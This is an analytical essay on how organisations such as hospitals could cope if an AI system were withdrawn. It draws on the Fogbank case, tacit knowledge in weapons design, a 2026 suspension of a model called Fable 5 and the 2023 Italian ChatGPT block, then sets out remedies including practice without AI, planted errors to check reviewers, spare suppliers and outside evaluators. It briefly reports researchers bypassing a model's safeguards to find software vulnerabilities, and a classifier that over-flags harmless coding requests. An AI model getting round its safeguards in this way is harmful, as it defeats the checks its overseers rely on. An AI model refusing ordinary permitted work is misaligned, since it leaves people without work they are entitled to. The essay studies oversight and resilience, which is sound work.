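The hospital first has to decide what must continue. Urgent scans, checks on drug doses and decisions about intensive care can't wait, but most letters and billing can. If the AI disappears, the radiologists can read 150 scans a day, which easily covers the urgent ones. The other 150 each day join a queue that reaches 1,050 after a week and 4,500 after 30 days. Some of those 4,500 patients will have an undetected cancer, so the hospital passes the test for a week but probably not for a month.

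Next it has to find out who can still do the work without AI. If two of the five radiologists have only ever worked with AI, the other three can read 90 scans a day. They also have to teach their colleagues, and if that takes one day in five, the average falls to 72 scans a day, which leaves very little room for illness or a busy night in the emergency department.

A radiologist who is out of practice might need a few weeks of retraining, but one who never learned could need years, since specialist training in radiology lasts five years in Britain. The hospital could borrow staff from its neighbours, unless they had lost the same system at the same time.

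Hospitals have already lost their ordinary computers for long periods. In May 2021, criminals encrypted the systems of Ireland's Health Service Executive. Staff went back to pen and paper, and the service took about four months to restore all its servers. It is therefore reasonable to plan for a withdrawal lasting months, although going back to paper records is easier than to unaided diagnosis.

### Fogbank

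The United States has tried to recover a skill it had almost completely lost. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The work required a material known as Fogbank, last made in the 1980s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities.

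The agency knew all this at the start and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning the process. The agency stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 because it had moved the money to other programmes, and resumed it a year later. It dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, even though it had warned against that assumption in its review of an earlier warhead.

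In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million in total. The agency spent $22 million solving the production problems, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million keeping the assembly plant on stand-by, which included maintaining technicians' skills while they had no warheads to assemble.

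Better records might not have prevented the problem. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* that the old process had depended on an impurity in the raw material, which modern purification had removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have recorded its importance.

It is hard to say how much of the delay came from lost knowledge. GAO thinks the agency might have avoided the delay by following its own plan, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor management mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. But a country that has lost a skill will often have to rebuild it under ordinary management. In other ways this was an easy case. The agency needed a single material and had several years' notice, and the Navy could keep its old warheads in service by replacing ageing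 parts. The $69 million was about 2% of the programme's estimated cost in 2009. Money was less of a constraint than time, and patients waiting for a diagnosis have less time than the Navy did.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi had already argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that this kind of loss could affect whole weapons programmes. Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. If weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, later designers would have to reinvent some of this knowledge.

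*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of research, describes what happened when other countries tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb, with a sketch and measurements. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, but they took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

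These comparisons are suggestive, but they don't separate the need for tacit knowledge from other difficulties. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and drawings could not help much with that. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. If AI were withdrawn, people might likewise recover a rough version of a skill long before the full one.

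The weapons laboratories had also moved much of their work into computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the programs still needed human judgement. By 1995 only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the country, and the number was falling fast.

### When Fable 5 disappeared

In June 2026 the US government withdrew a leading AI model worldwide within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June Anthropic received a US export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter containing the order gave no details of the security concern.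 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension began.

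When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A group called BridgeMind reported that the model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, but nobody has independently verified this, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Users can therefore lose some of a model's usefulness while it is still nominally available.

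Nobody seems to have measured and published how the suspension affected users' work. The suspension would have been a poor withdrawal test anyway, because users had only had access to Fable 5 for three days and could still use Anthropic's other models.

We learn even less from ordinary outages, since they usually end within a day. ChatGPT, for example, was partly unavailable for much of 10 June 2025 after a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers. People can deal with an outage that short by doing something else until it ends.

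The best measurements come from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first compared the output of over 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers, they found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The two analyses are hard to reconcile, many Italians got round the block, and ChatGPT was only four months old. A similar study today might well find a larger effect.

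The Fable 5 case also shows why a safety regulator should care about the withdrawal test. Anthropic disagreed with the order but thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. A government can use that power with fairly little disruption three days after a launch. If hospitals had relied on the model for three years, the government might not dare to use it, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict.

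### Practice and tutoring

The most direct remedy is to make people do the work without AI from time to time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for anyone who supervises an AI agent, and Kaminov wants hospitals, utilities and governments to hold regular exercises without their best systems. If our radiologists worked without AI one day in 20, at half their usual speed, the hospital would lose 2.5% of its output.

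Examining some patients without AI might also harm them. If AI does help doctors find adenomas in an extra 8% of patients, then doctors who examine 50 of every 1,000 patients without it would miss adenomas in about four of those 50. Hospitals can avoid this by having doctors practise on old recordings, or by having the AI check each case after the doctor has finished.

Practice plausibly preserves skills, but nobody has established how much is enough. One day in 20 may be enough for a doctor with 28 years' experience but far too little for a trainee. Practice also can't maintain a skill that someone never learned.

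Learners need a different remedy, such as a tutor that gives hints and withholds answers. This has better evidence than most of the remedies, because the Turkish school trial found that it avoided most of the harm an ordinary chatbot did. Its main weakness is that pupils can get the answer from another chatbot. Schools would still need supervised work and exams without AI, and teachers would have to spend time preparing the hints.

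### Asking for a person's judgement first

Another option is to let the machine help with every case but show its answer only after the person has recorded her own. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment. It should prevent her from anchoring on the machine's answer, and it leaves a record of how often she would have been right alone.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar designs with 199 people who were making decisions about meals with an AI's help. In one of the other designs people had to wait for the advice, and in the other they had to ask for it. People were less likely to follow bad advice with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. Those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so customers may switch the protection off if a company lets them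 choose.

Recording a judgement first also uses up much of the time AI was supposed to save. If our radiologists did it for every scan, they would be back to reading 30 a day, although the machine might catch some of their mistakes. If they did it for one scan in ten, chosen at random, they could still read about 55 a day, down from 60. The sample would keep them in practice and show whether their skill was declining.

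Having people write down their own answer before they see the machine's works less well for AI agents, because a 200-step plan is harder to write down than a diagnosis.

### Planted errors and rested reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues propose many measures for agents. Developers could limit what an agent may do without approval and group related actions, so that the user reviews a finished piece of work instead of dozens of separate requests. Before a serious step, the agent could ask the user what evidence would change her mind. Employers could give reviewers breaks, share long tasks between shifts, and stop rewarding reviewers for how much they approve. They could also make sure that reviewers don't benefit from the results they approve. The Post Office had that conflict of interest when it prosecuted people over money it said they owed it.

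Planting known errors in the agent's work is one of the most useful ideas on the list, because it measures whether oversight is working. Airport security already does something similar, with software that adds false images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 actions a day, two of which contain planted errors. After 50 days she will have seen 100 planted errors. If she caught 60, her employer knows that she misses 40% of such errors, give or take 10 percentage points, and can give her a rest or more training.

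But planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of, and somebody has to remove any that the reviewer misses. Mitchell and colleagues also admit that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. If an employer measures how long reviewers spend on each decision, some reviewers will learn to leave the window open while they do something else.

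Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these measures together, so we don't know how large their combined effect would be. They do point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when the reviewer is too tired to notice that her judgement has got worse.

### Records and spare suppliers

Kaminov also wants code, policies and procedures to remain readable by qualified people without an AI's help. Good records cost less than keeping staff, and a hospital with no written account of its procedures would struggle to retrain anyone. However, Fogbank and the Soviet bomb suggest that even good records leave a lot out. People also have to keep them up to date. An AI system can help to write the records, but then somebody has to check that they describe what actually happens. The obvious way is to ask a competent outsider to do the job using only the records.

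Having several suppliers protects an organisation when one of them fails. If two AI services are each unavailable 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for less than an hour a year, compared with nearly 88 hours for either one alone. But suppliers that look separate may depend on the same model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. A customer with accounts at all three would still have lost access, because the order applied to the model itself.

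A customer with a second model from another company would have been safer, as long as it could move its data and workflows across quickly. An open-weight model running on the customer's own computers is safer still, since no supplier can switch it off remotely. But it may be less capable, and the customer needs suitable hardware and people to maintain it.

Spare suppliers are probably the most practical protection against a withdrawal like the one in June, but they don't preserve human skill. They could even weaken it, because managers who are sure some AI will always be available have less reason to pay for practice. Spare suppliers also help much less when the AI is available but wrong.

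### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

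On paper, Article 14 covers much of understanding, choosing and correcting. But Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether an overseer can realistically meet them at each decision. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to be able to do the job without the system, so a hospital could comply fully and still fail the withdrawal test after a month.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay gives companies and regulators time to agree technical standards, which might make the rules more useful. It also gives hospitals and employers at least another year to build their work around systems whose developers have not been required to design them for oversight.

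### Slowing down and letting outsiders in

All these remedies take time. If a hospital needs 18 months to run an exercise, retrain its staff and repeat the exercise, but its supplier replaces the model every six months, the hospital will always be testing an arrangement it no longer uses. That is a reason to care about how fast AI develops as well as how people use it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, then coordination within the industry, then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

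On 29 September, six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. METR's investigation of Anthropic, despite its redactions, gives a better idea of what outsiders might achieve. However, the investigation must have begun by about 20 August, before Amodei's essay appeared.

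Evaluators who stay inside a company could learn much more than those who only visit, and they could warn the public if AI development was moving too fast for people to supervise. But they could only warn unless someone gave them or a regulator the power to act. Their presence also wouldn't keep radiologists practised at reading scans themselves.

### Who would pay?

An organisation that keeps spare human competence has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't. Kaminov observes that the more dependable AI becomes, the more wasteful this looks. Suppose a company could keep a trained reserve for £1 million a year, and each year has a 2% chance of losing access to AI for a month, which would cost it £20 million. The reserve would save the company only £400,000 a year on average, less than it costs to keep. But if the same withdrawal would cost customers and the public another £60 million,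 the reserve would save £1.6 million a year on average across all of them, which makes it worth having.

Organisations that face rare emergencies often share the cost of preparing for them. Ten hospitals might share one emergency team because they seldom need it on the same day. The loss of an AI model would probably affect all ten at once, so each would need its own reserve or the government would have to keep a very large one.

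A regulator could require every hospital or bank to keep a minimum reserve, so that no competitor gained by cutting it. Governments could also pay for the reserve, as Britain pays power stations to stand ready for times when electricity is scarce, and as the United States paid $24 million for its idle warhead assembly line. In either case, the regulator would need to hold surprise exercises, because a reserve can easily exist only on paper. Publishing the results would show patients and customers which organisations could cope, and might persuade some of them to pay a little more to use those organisations.

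Foreign competitors wouldn't face the same rules, but the disadvantage may be smaller than it sounds. An industry that grows by 10% a year and gives up 3% of its output to maintain a reserve is about four months behind where it would have been.

The cost of a reserve also depends on its purpose. However fast AI gets, practising without it one day in 20 would reduce a person's output by at most 5%. But to do all the work by hand, our hospital would need ten radiologists instead of five. If AI let each radiologist read 600 scans a day instead of 60, the hospital would need 20 times as many people to do the work by hand as it would with AI. A society could probably afford to keep the knowledge and enough staff for emergencies, but not the whole workforce that AI had replaced.
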